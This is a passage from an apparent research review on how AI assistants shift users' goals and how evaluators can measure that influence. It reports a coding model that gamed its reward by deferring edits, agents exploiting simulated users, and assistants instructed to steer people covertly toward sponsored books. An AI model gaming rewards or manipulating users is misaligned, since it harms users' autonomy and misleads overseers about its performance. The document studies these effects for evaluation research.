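In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, later found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those in which the assistant confirms a delusion or tells the user to end a relationship. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model directly on those ratings could lead it to produce more such conversations.

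Sharma and colleagues also examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs, or taken actions they later regretted, in a small fraction of 1% of them. They detected no case in which the assistant had demonstrably distorted a user's value judgements, the category closest to a changed goal. They caution that people often don't realise this has happened or don't return to say so, so we can't tell from the data how often users' goals changed. The data also can't show whether training on approval caused any of the behaviour they saw.

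*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives a more direct account of learning from real users. It describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding model on users' responses and released a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it had not written. The developers noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

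Assistants also ask clarifying questions to find out what a user wants, so a transcript full of them could look like careful service. Jackson and colleagues report that the model's behaviour changed, but give no evidence that users came to want different software. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that a model improves if it raises a reward that accurately reflects what users want. This argument assumes that the model does not affect what users want.

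### What later training experiments have left untested

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown a model learning to move users to an easier goal in an open-ended task. Researchers have developed better ways to train assistants over whole conversations, but many of their experiments could not reveal this behaviour because they kept the user's goal fixed.

*User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) trains a system that recommends films through conversation. Each conversation ends when the system recommends a target film or runs out of turns. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) makes the simulated user harder to understand by hiding part of each reply from the agent, without changing the task or reward. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on task rewards using a learned simulator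 that stays fixed while the agent improves.

Simulated users can also skip the stage at which a real person's goal changes. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person who is choosing a voice for an assistant. The person accepts a Colombian voice, has problems with it, and then asks for a Mexican one. The simulated version of that person asks for the Mexican voice straight away. An agent trained with this simulated user never interacts with a user who is still open to either voice.

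Agents do learn to exploit simulated users in other ways. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent earns more reward by adapting to the quirks of the model playing the user. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user improved faster in training but performed worse in later tests than one trained with a more varied user. High training scores can therefore be misleading, but the agent had learned its simulator's patterns without changing the simulated user's goal.

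Other studies involve pressure on users' goals, but the researchers introduced that pressure themselves. *UserLM-R1* (2026) tests simulated users against agents that use false urgency and similar tactics to make the users abandon their original goals. *CogManip* (2026) instructs existing models to push users toward a particular option and finds that the models tend to use emotional control. These studies show that language models can use such tactics when asked to, but not that ordinary training for a high score would lead a model to discover them.

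A direct test would need simulated users with open end points. Researchers would train an assistant with final-goal scoring, using Dana's earlier scores of 0.7 for a village plan and 0.9 for a resort plan. They could compare how often new users ended up wanting resorts with the assistant before and after training. To help isolate the cause, they could repeat the training from the original assistant with both plans scored 0.8. If this version moved just as many users toward resorts, the difference between the scores could not be the reason.

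## How far assistants shift what people want

Several experiments published in 2026 tested how assistants influence real people rather than simulated ones. Different experiments measured effects on choices, stated preferences, beliefs or values. A choice is the option a person picks, such as a resort, and a stated preference is what she says she would pick. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that the resort is quiet. A value is a broad aim she weighs against others, such as success or caring for her family.

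A user's choice, beliefs and goal can change separately. Dana could switch to another hotel without changing her goal, if both hotels meet her requirements. News of the building work could change her beliefs about the coast but not her wish for quiet. The most direct evidence of a changed goal would be lists of her requirements from before and after the conversation. None of the main experiments collected such lists, so applying their results to users' goals takes some inference.

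### Persuading people to choose a sponsored book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to treat as sponsored. If sponsorship had made no difference, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book.

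Each person used one of five versions of the shop:

- In search placement, an ordinary search page put unlabelled sponsored books at the top of the results.
- In chat placement, an assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- In active persuasion, the assistant had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- In labelled persuasion, it had the same instructions, but people saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label.
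- In concealed persuasion, it had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The table shows how many people chose a sponsored book, with 95% confidence intervals. The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
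|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

Moving the shop into a chat made little difference by itself. People chose sponsored books 4.4 percentage points more often in chat than in search, with an interval from −3.9 to 12.7, so the true effect could be zero. Telling the assistant to persuade people added another 34.4 points (25.4 to 43.3), which means about one in three people chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen a different one. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly.

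The persuasion rate was 5.7 points lower with the label, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the data are consistent with a modest protective effect or none. The labelled and concealed groups also came from a second study, about two weeks after the first, so comparing them with the other three groups assumes that the two studies' participants were alike.

The assistants promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the rest. Under active persuasion, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they more often described unsponsored books flatly or with caveats. Both habits were associated with users choosing sponsored books more often, but the study did not vary them experimentally, so it can't show that they caused those choices. Outright false claims were rare. Dana's resort assistant could do much the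 same by describing the village in one dull, accurate sentence.

This greatly changed which books people chose, but it may have had little effect on what they wanted. Each catalogue search returned to the assistant the five books that best matched the request, one of which was sponsored. Someone who asked for a gripping historical novel could choose the sponsored one without changing her goal.

### The keep-or-cash test

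Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people wanted the books they had chosen. Each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. If the assistants had only worn people down, they should have readily taken the money. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and no two groups differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had genuinely convinced people.

That conclusion seems too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet more than 60% of every group gave theirs up for a dollar, so few people can have been strongly attached to any choice. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so people had no reason to like them less than the others. The test suggests that people who heard the sales pitch valued their books about as much as everyone else did. It can't show whether they would have preferred a different book if the assistant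 had described that one as warmly.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let people decide again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points after search placement, which could easily be due to chance. It fell by 3.2 points after chat placement and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues call these falls modest, since most people who had kept their book still kept it. But fewer than 40% had kept it to begin with, so a fall of 5 points amounts to about one in seven of them.

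Some of those people may have felt that the assistant had manipulated them. But the figures include people who had chosen unsponsored books, and the share also fell in the chat group that received no persuasion. It fell as much among people who had seen the labels as among those who hadn't. Hearing that they had been in a study of AI manipulation may have put some people off the whole exercise. The result is weak evidence that people regretted being persuaded, and keeping a book is also weak evidence that they were happy about it.

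Satisfaction would have been a poor guide to these shifts. People in all four chat groups reported a better experience and more satisfaction than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book would suit them and no more likely to say they would read it in the next month. An evaluator who relied on satisfaction would have ranked the search page, which shifted hardly anyone, below the assistant that shifted a third of its users.

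### When ratings do not register influence

A second experiment looked more closely at ratings. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an assistant and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that people could reasonably disagree about the order. In every conversation, the assistant argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance and presented it as its own judgment.

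The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately. For half the participants, the assistant matched its manner to the person's personality, for instance by using more exclamation marks with an extravert. For half of these participants and half of the rest, it tied its arguments to the person's values and circumstances, such as their job, age or income. This produced four groups of 60.

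Matching the assistant's manner had no reliable effect on the rankings, but tailoring its arguments did. The share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of moving further toward the assistant's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). The lower end of that interval would be a fairly small effect.

People with the tailored assistant said they felt more influenced. But Rahman and colleagues detected no change in any of seven ratings of the assistant: answer quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether people would use it again.

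Suppose a travel company tests two versions of Dana's assistant and keeps whichever gets better ratings. One version ties its case for the resort to her job and her tiredness, and moves many more customers toward it. If both versions get the same ratings, the test won't alert the company to this influence or give it a reason to reject that version. Equal ratings wouldn't favor the more influential version either. But if the company also earns a commission on resorts, or if resort plans are easier to get right, that version will have an advantage that the ratings don't offset.

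The ratings may still have changed by less than the experiment could detect. A comparison of two groups of 120 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point if ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Smaller differences would usually go unnoticed, especially after correcting for testing seven ratings at once. A developer who trains on millions of ratings could amplify even a difference of a tenth of a point, and this experiment wouldn't show whether that difference favoured influence or discouraged it. To show that ratings don't respond, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is negligible and then show that the true difference is almost certainly smaller.

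In one comparison, people whose first ranking was further from the assistant's moved more toward it, yet judged its advice less correct. The difference in movement is partly because someone who already agrees with the assistant can't move any closer. Even so, the comparison shows that people can move toward advice they rate poorly.

Every group talked to an assistant that argued for a ranking, so the experiment doesn't show how much the assistant influenced people overall. Some of the 35.0% who changed their minds without tailored arguments might have done so after thinking again. Tailoring also doesn't always help. Rahman and colleagues note that in earlier studies, political messages that an AI tailored to people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones.

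### An assistant told not to take sides

The assistants in the book and stock experiments had a target to promote. Two of the researchers behind the stock experiment also studied assistants with no target. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. One stranger had to decide whether to take a better job in another city, though their partner preferred their current city.

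Participants wrote about three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. They had no AI help with the first or the third. Before writing about the second, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told each model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values or recommend what to do. The other 50 read a fixed text that an AI had written about the dilemma.

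The questionnaire asked people to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled someone who cared about a given thing. The main score measured how much weight they gave to personal aims, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and other people's welfare. All the groups initially gave more weight to social aims. After the conversations, the three groups that had talked to a model leaned toward personal ones. Compared with the readers, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations).

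A second measure was how far each group's whole pattern of values moved from its starting point. The pattern moved by 0.41 points with ChatGPT (95% interval 0.22 to 0.62), 0.39 with Claude (0.28 to 0.52) and 0.36 with Gemini (0.21 to 0.54). Among the readers it moved by 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28), in a different direction.

Most of the change came from people giving more weight to achievement and status. They did not report caring much less about others. By the end of the third task, which took about six minutes, the groups' average scores differed from the readers' by between −0.06 and 0.08, and none of those differences was significant. Although the average had returned to about where it started, the spread had changed. After the third task, people who had talked to a model varied less than the readers in how strongly they ranked some values above others.

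Even a shift that fades within minutes matters under final-goal scoring, because Dana states her final goal as the conversation ends, when this kind of influence would be strongest. She may also book the holiday before the shift fades.

The cause of the shift is less clear. The readers also saw AI-written text, so such text can't explain the whole difference. But their text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the models could introduce others. The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer. The new considerations, the exchange itself or the extra time to think could each be responsible. Nobody faced the second dilemma without AI, so the experiment can't show what effect the text alone had.

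Rahman and colleagues did not expect that telling an assistant to stay neutral would guarantee that it had no effect on what people want. They cite a 2025 study by Wise, Zhou and colleagues as evidence that an assistant prompted to stay neutral can still shift people's preferences after a short exchange, but they don't report the size of the shift. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot prompted to change people's moral judgments had an effect that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats left those judgments unchanged. The two results are compatible because Teng's neutral chats were unrelated to those judgments.

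Seven ratings of the assistant together accounted for only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's values shifted, which could have been chance. As in the stock experiment, there may be a weak relationship that the sample was too small to detect.

The study also doesn't show that anyone gave different advice because their values had shifted, since the researchers didn't score which side the advice took. But people's advice shared more words with the replies they had received than with the replies the same model gave someone else about the same dilemma. So an assistant's wording can end up in what people write as their own view, much as "good road access" might pass from an assistant's summary into Dana's goal.

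### Coming to prefer an AI for emotional support

An assistant may also change what people want just by letting them try it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) first asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. Across one survey and two experiments, the 1,951 participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI by 0.79 points on the rating scale (95% interval 0.71 to 0.88), but also more judgmental by 1.32 points (1.24 to 1.40).

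In the two experiments, the researchers then ignored these choices and assigned partners at random, so some people who wanted a human got GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6, and some who wanted an AI got a human. Participants exchanged messages with their partners for five minutes. The models and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

People who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted one at first. Only those who had chosen an AI rated its support as better than a human's, so the others came to prefer AI more without rating it better. This is another way ratings can fail to reflect a change in what people want.

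Shi and colleagues followed this with a 28-day study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Participants' preferences about whom to approach with personal matters shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

Nobody had told these assistants to recruit users, and much of the change may be ordinary learning. A person who expects an AI to be cold and finds it kind has a reason to try it again. The move away from humans is harder to assess. Shi and colleagues describe these choices as path-dependent: earlier experiences shape later choices. Someone who keeps choosing the AI may have fewer chances to find out that a friend would be kinder than she expects.

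### How long the changes last

The experiments measured duration too differently for their results to be compared directly. The book and stock experiments each lasted a single session, so they don't show whether any change lasted into the following week. The shift in values disappeared within minutes. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people stated their new preferences right after a five-minute chat. The 28-day study shows how preferences changed while people kept using an AI, but not how long a change would last after they stopped.

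Some changes in belief have lasted much longer. In a study cited in the stock experiment's paper, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. One plausible explanation is that people may remember a convincing argument, while their answers to a questionnaire about values depend partly on what is on their minds at the time. The difference could also be because the AI in the conspiracy study was trying to change people's minds and the one in the values study wasn't.

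If Dana's wish for a resort depends on what she is thinking about at the moment, asking her again the next day might reveal that it has faded. If it rests on a belief that the assistant gave her, she will probably give the same answer, and she may be right to if the belief is true.

A further experiment, reported in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), tested the effect of wording alone. In a chat, 1,100 people made hypothetical decisions, such as which of two colleges to work for. Some read that they already worked at one of the colleges. People tended to favour an option more when the chatbot presented it as their current situation. An assistant that has drafted a resort itinerary could create the same bias by asking Dana whether she wants to "keep" the resort or "switch" to a village. Because the decisions were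 hypothetical, the study can't show how strong the effect would be in a decision with real consequences.

### What this means for goals formed during a task

In the book and stock experiments, the researchers set the assistant's target before the conversation began. The results show that capable models can move people toward a target when instructed to, but not how far an assistant will move people without such instructions. The chat that merely put sponsored books at the top of its list barely moved anyone.

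The experiments on values and emotional support come closer to the way Dana forms her goal, because the assistant had no assigned answer and people still changed. But participants in the values experiments were advising strangers, and those in the emotional support experiments were choosing whom to talk to. None of them started with a vague request, added requirements over several turns and then judged a finished piece of work against those requirements.

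Dana might be easier to influence than these participants because she begins with few firm preferences and knows little about the region. An exploratory analysis in the stock experiment suggested that people with less expertise were more open to the assistant's advice. But she might be harder to influence because a holiday costs far more than an e-book and she is paying for it herself, so she has more reason to check what the assistant tells her.

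Even a large effect on Dana's goal wouldn't show that the influence was unwelcome. A reader may love the sponsored novel, and an investor may be glad to be told of a risk she had missed. A person who never thought of confiding in an AI may find that it helps. To find out whether the influence was welcome, researchers would have to ask people who know how the assistant influenced them and what else they could have had. The debriefing in the book experiment came close, since it told people which books were sponsored, but it only let them exchange the book they had picked for a dollar, not choose again.

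## How to measure an assistant's influence on a user's goal

A transcript alone cannot show how much an assistant influenced a user's goal. If Dana asks for a resort after the assistant describes one, she may have wanted a resort anyway, or she may have been equally open to a village. To tell which, an evaluator needs evidence of what she would have asked for if the assistant had said something different.

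### What a record of choices can hide

Biechy and colleagues prove a precise result of this kind for a simpler situation, called a multi-armed bandit. A user repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how often each one pays off. Option k succeeds with a fixed probability, μ_k, but the user may misread the outcome. She sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. This bias is static, meaning that u and v never change and do not depend on what she already believes. To her, the option appears to succeed with probability

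ν_k = uμ_k + v(1 − μ_k).

In one of their examples, u is 0.75, v is 0.15, and four options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time. The options appear to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time, respectively. The figure for the third option is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51.

An unbiased user could have four options that really do succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. If both users have seen the same outcomes so far, they hold the same beliefs, choose each option with the same probability, and have the same chance of seeing a success next. Any given sequence of choices is therefore as likely for one user as for the other.

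The theorem assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and choose by Thompson sampling, which means that each user draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. The observer sees her choices but not the actual outcomes or her perception of them. Under these conditions, no method of telling the two users apart can keep both of its error rates below one half, however many choices the observer sees. In simulations, several classifiers were right about 50% of the time.

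A static bias can reverse the ranking of the options. If u is 0.30 and v is 0.80, an option that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 50% of the time, while one that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 70% of the time. The user will tend to favour the worse option, and an observer who trusts her choices will conclude that it is better.

### An active test for confirmation bias

Biechy and colleagues also describe a test for confirmation bias. In their model, a biased user always notices an option's successes, but the more confident she is in the option, the less likely she is to notice its failures. To test for this bias, the observer makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in it and switches, while a biased user keeps seeing successes and stays. If the user was confident enough in the option beforehand and the run of failures is long enough,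 the observer can tell from her next choice whether she is biased, with an error rate no higher than a limit the observer chooses.

In simulations, the test reached 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds when the observer forced the user to keep choosing the failing option. In another version, the observer made the option fail only when the user chose it freely. This took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real interactions and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

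This test does not solve the original problem, because it relies on a different bias. If a user with a static bias never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she and her unbiased counterpart both see the forced failures correctly, and their choices remain indistinguishable. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two users differently, but the theorem doesn't establish how easy their choices would be to tell apart. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

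These results are about biased perception of payoffs, and the user in the model always wants success, so they apply to Dana only by analogy. Her transcript also contains her reasons and questions, so the theorem does not prove that it is uninformative. But the difficulty is similar, because different causes can produce the same record. A similar remedy also applies. Evaluators can change the interaction and see whether the user's behaviour changes too. They can do this without deceiving anyone, by giving different people different conversations.

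### Recording the goal before the conversation

The simplest addition to a transcript is a list of Dana's requirements from before the conversation. Comparing it with a list from the end shows how her stated goal changed, but not whether the assistant caused the change, since she may have changed her mind while thinking about the trip.

Asking for the list can also create a goal. Dana has decided only on a week "somewhere quiet". If a form asks where she would like to go, she may write "the coast" just to have an answer. If she later chooses the mountains, comparing the two lists would make it look as if the assistant had changed her preference, though she may not have had one. Letting her answer "undecided" would help avoid this error.

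Asking people about their plans can change what they do later. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In one study they describe, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. In a commentary with the same title, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that another review reached a different conclusion, and they consider the case for using such questions in public health limited. Much of this research concerns behaviour such as health checks and purchases, so it is only indirect evidence of how a question would affect Dana's goal.

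Measuring a baseline may also make people harder to influence. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants made ten decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, supposedly so that an AI could assess their moral views. Their decisions after seeing the assessment were nearly identical to those before it. The researchers suspected that the first ten decisions had led people to settle on explicit rules, so in their next study they presented the assessment before the task.

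Survey research on repeated questions is somewhat reassuring. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared experiments that question people before and after a treatment with experiments that question them only afterwards. The preprint reports that, across six studies, asking twice made the estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. But surveys usually ask for an opinion on a stated issue, and people who have to come up with a goal themselves may react differently to being asked twice.

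Researchers can check whether recording a user's initial goal affects the final one by recording the initial goals of a random half of the participants. If the two halves end up with different goals on average, the recording had an effect. Researchers can also avoid asking the same questions twice. In the values experiment, Rahman and colleagues split a 57-item questionnaire into three sets of 19, which they first tested on 100 people to check that the sets gave similar results. They then gave each participant a different set each time, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. An evaluator of travel assistants might ask people to judge one set of sample holidays before the conversation and a different set after it.

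### Comparing people with and without an assistant

A control group with no assistant shows how users' goals develop without one. Assignment to the groups must be random, because people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't. Li and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot study in which the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the study could not show that the extra use caused them.

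If researchers also record goals beforehand, they can estimate the assistant's average effect by subtraction:

effect = (change with the assistant) − (change without it).

Suppose people rate twice, from 0 to 10, how much they want a mountain holiday. The average rises from 4 to 7 with an assistant and from 4 to 5 without one, so the assistant's estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points. The subtraction removes any effect of giving the first rating that is the same in both groups. It does not correct the estimate if giving that rating made people less open to the assistant's suggestions.

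*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a comparison group of this kind. Participants decided how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some to another person, and some to nobody. Including human advisers helps separate the effect of an AI from the effect of advice in general. Neither kind of advice changed the average split, but comparing averages could miss influence that pushed some people to give more and others to give less.

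The groups may also differ in more than whether they have an assistant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant completed ten tasks, some with no chatbot, some with an ordinary one and some with a more sycophantic one. People with a chatbot talked to it for two and a half to four minutes before their final decision, while people without one decided straight away. Any difference between having a chatbot and not having one could therefore come partly from the extra time to think, although this does not affect the comparison between the two chatbots. Giving the same person several treatments works well for separate decisions, but Dana would carry what she learned in one conversation about her holiday into the next.

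The result also depends on what help the comparison group can use instead. A difference between the groups doesn't show whether the assistant helped people discover a preference they already had or construct a new one. If people who sleep badly in the heat list "cool nights" only when an assistant asks about sleep, the comparison counts that requirement as influence, even though they already cared about it.

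### Comparing assistants that suggest different things

Researchers can instead randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in what they suggest. For example, one might describe a village first and the other a resort. Everyone's conversation is about the same length, so differences between the groups' final goals must come from the suggestions or from chance. This is the practical version of asking whether Dana would form the same requirement in a different conversation. If the assistants also differ in tone or underlying model, the researchers cannot tell which difference mattered.

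This design cannot detect influence that the assistants share. If both lead people to spend more, their users may end up with the same high budget. In the values experiment, each of the three assistants shifted people's values relative to the readers, but the largest gap between any two assistants was 0.145 points, too small for the study to distinguish from chance. Comparing only the assistants would have given no evidence that any of them had influenced anyone.

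The result also gives little information about individuals. Suppose 70% of people want mountains after talking to the assistant that describes a village first, and 30% do after talking to the other. Then at least 40% of people would end up with a different goal depending on which assistant they talked to. The figure could be as high as 100%, if 70% follow whichever suggestion they hear first and 30% react against it. If nobody reacts against a suggestion, the figure is exactly 40%. None of these calculations shows whether Dana is one of the people affected.

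### Asking again after a delay or disclosure

Asking Dana again a week later shows whether she still holds the goal without the assistant in front of her. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes the opinion shift it found as "likely transient", and a delayed question can test such expectations.

A goal that fades was probably not a firm preference, though Dana may also have talked to a friend or looked at her bank balance in the meantime. Even a lasting goal could be the result of the assistant's influence. Asking the same question, after the same delay, of a second group that talked to a different assistant would help to show whether it is. The assistants' influence is fading if the two groups' goals grow more alike, and has lasted if they remain different.

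Disclosure tests whether Dana keeps her goal once she knows that the assistant had a reason to promote the resort. But the news may annoy her so much that she rejects a resort that suits her. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that fewer people kept their book after disclosure, even in the chat group that had received no persuasion. An evaluator therefore needs to know how people react to disclosure when the assistant has not tried to persuade them, and should let people choose again from all the options.

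### Scoring plans against other people's goals

These designs show whether goals differ. To find out how much the difference affects an assistant's score, an evaluator can score each plan against goals that other people formed. In the earlier table, the village plan scored 0.7 under the village goal and 0.2 under the resort goal, and the resort plan scored 0.9 under the resort goal and 0.3 under the village goal.

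Suppose researchers randomly assign many people who make Dana's opening request to one of her two assistants, and everyone assigned to the same assistant forms the same goal. Each assistant's plans score well only against the goals it helped form. The plans average (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8 against goals formed with the same assistant and (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25 against goals formed with the other.

Real groups would be more mixed. A plan made for Dana should suit her better than it suits a stranger, whether or not an assistant influenced either of them. If researchers only compared each plan's score under its own user's goal with its score under the other group's goals, they would mistake ordinary personalization for influence. They also need to score each plan against the goals of other people who used the same assistant.

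The next table shows why, assuming large groups in which every user wants either a village or a resort and gets the matching plan.

| Share wanting a village, by assistant | User's own goal | Other users of the same assistant | Users of the other assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.800 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.800 | 0.624 | 0.426 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.250 |

Final-goal scoring gives an average of 0.800 in every row, even though the assistants did not affect each other's results in the first row and determined everyone's goal in the last. The gap between the last two columns increases with the assistants' influence, from 0 to 0.198 to 0.550. In the first row, comparing the user's own goal with the other group's goals would have given a gap of 0.275, even though there was no difference in influence.

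The gap in this example is 0.55 × (p − q)², where p and q are the shares of the two groups that want a village. Squaring makes the gap insensitive to small differences. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other want a village, the gap is only 0.022, which random variation could easily hide. When goals fall into clear categories, comparing the percentages directly is a better test. Cross-scoring is more useful when everyone has a different list of requirements, or when the evaluator wants to know how much the differences between goals affect scores.

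The numbers in this example are invented, and no published study appears to have applied the full method to goals that people formed with different assistants. The closest equivalent is in the values experiment, where Rahman and colleagues measured the share of distinct content words in a person's advice that also appeared in the model's replies. This share was 5.2 to 6.8 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation than for someone else's with the same model about the same dilemma. Like the comparison with other users of the same assistant, this separates what is specific to one person from what the group has in common. But it measures shared wording, not how well a plan meets a goal.

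Research on personalisation uses similar controls. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses examples of a person's past judgements to predict which AI responses she will prefer. As a control, it also predicts her judgements from other people's examples. Predictions from a person's own examples were better for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and for 15 of 21 on harmlessness. *UPSHIFT* (2026) adjusts a model's replies to suit 40 simulated users and uses adjustments made for other users as a control. Both methods test whether a system has captured something particular to a user, but not whether the system helped to form it.

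### Why influence is not yet steering or harm

Suppose the resort assistant moves many people toward resorts in an experiment. This shows influence relative to the comparison group, but it doesn't establish steering, because the assistant might just have more information about resorts.

Researchers can test for steering by changing who benefits from the assistant's recommendations. If they move the commission from resorts to villages and the assistant starts promoting villages, its recommendations depend on the commission. Salvi and colleagues similarly chose at random which books the assistant had to promote, so the books' merits could not explain the extra attention it gave them. If the incentive was present during training, removing it afterwards may not reveal its effect, because the assistant may keep the behavior it learned. Researchers would have to train versions of the assistant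 under different incentives and compare them.

Evaluators need to judge harm separately from influence. Li and colleagues point out that people often seek advice to change their beliefs or actions, so a study has to specify what would count as an adverse outcome and examine whether the AI caused it. For Dana, an adverse outcome might be paying more than she can afford or regretting the trip after learning about the alternatives. Li and colleagues also suggest checking whether users understood a recommendation's purpose, considered meaningful alternatives and could decline or revise the recommendation. Dana's decision could fail all of these checks even if she enjoyed the holiday, so evaluators should report the quality of the decision separately from its outcome.

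### Who proposed each requirement

Experiments show how much goals change on average, but not where in a conversation the changes come from. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for tracing them. A language model divides the conversation into small actions, lists the requirements that emerge, and records who created, revised or deleted each one. It then judges whether earlier actions contributed to a requirement directly, by stating it, or indirectly, by prompting the other party to state it. In manual checks, these steps were more than 90% accurate.

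Across 638 real conversations, assistants made 11% to 26% of the contributions to shaping goals, depending on the kind of task. They rarely set the overall aim but more often added specific requirements, creating about 38% of them in planning tasks. In simulations, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions, as Dana does.

These records can show a problem with scoring by the number of requirements met. In the simulations, assistants satisfied 75.1% of the requirements they created but only 62.7% of those the user created, mainly because assistants often introduced a requirement and fulfilled it in the same turn. Without those cases, the figure for their own requirements was 61.5%. If Dana's assistant proposes "a hotel with a pool" while recommending a hotel that has one, it will be scored on a requirement it has already met.

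The records can also help users notice such additions. Ten people planned trips with an AI and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Nine said it had shown them something they had missed, and one was surprised by how much the AI had decided without being told. Kim, Mindel and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have swayed participants' judgement of who had contributed what.

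But whoever first proposes a requirement may not have caused the user to hold it. The assistant may mention cool nights a minute before Dana would have raised them herself. Dana may be the first to say "no cooking", but only because the assistant has just praised the resort's restaurant. CoTrace tries to capture the effect of that praise as indirect influence, but it still judges from the transcript. Kim, Mindel and colleagues describe its scores as estimates, not ground-truth measures of responsibility or quality.

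The records are most useful for deciding what to test. If they show that the assistant often proposes "no cooking", researchers can stop it from mentioning meals in a random half of conversations. Suppose 40% of users end up with that requirement when the assistant mentions meals and 35% when it doesn't. Mentioning meals then raised the share by only five percentage points, even if the assistant was the first to propose "no cooking" in nearly every conversation where it mentioned meals.

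## Scoring rules that take influence into account

An evaluator who has measured an assistant's influence still has to decide how that influence should affect the score. Carroll and colleagues examined five rules for this, in addition to real-time, final and initial reward. In the formulas below, R_θ is again the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to a step, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

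### Using the goals a person would have had anyway

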